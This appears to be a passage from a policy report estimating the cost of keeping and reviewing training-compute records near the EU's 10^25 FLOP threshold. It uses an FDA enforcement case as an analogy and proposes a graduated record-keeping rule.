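Correcting bad records can cost much more than keeping good ones. FDA told Ava to commission an independent review of every trial injection from the previous five years and a separate review of all rejected test results from the previous three. Other demands included an investigation that interviewed current and former staff, and a commitment to annual audits by a consultant for at least two years afterwards.

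The laboratory assumed earlier runs 50 large jobs a week, so a five-year review would cover 13,000 jobs. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 2,200 hours, which is more than one person's working year. Jobs whose engineers have left the company would probably take longer than ten minutes.

Prevention is easier to afford, at least near the EU threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Hiring four people to maintain and review the records, at a total cost of $1 million a year, would add about 7% to the cost of one such run. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing, the same team would cost 0.1% of that spending, although the company would probably need a larger team. Strict rules would therefore favour the biggest developers to some extent.

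The team would be too expensive for a developer whose model takes 10^23 FLOP, since the reviewers would cost seven times as much as the training run, which costs about $140,000. But this developer can show that it is below the threshold with its cloud invoices alone.

A graduated rule could keep the burden proportionate. All developers that might approach the threshold would save job logs, configurations and hashes automatically, because nobody can recreate them later. Human review and outside audits would begin only when a lineage's total compute reached, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The automatic records must start earlier because a small developer may sell a checkpoint to a large one, and the buyer will need to know how much compute went into it.
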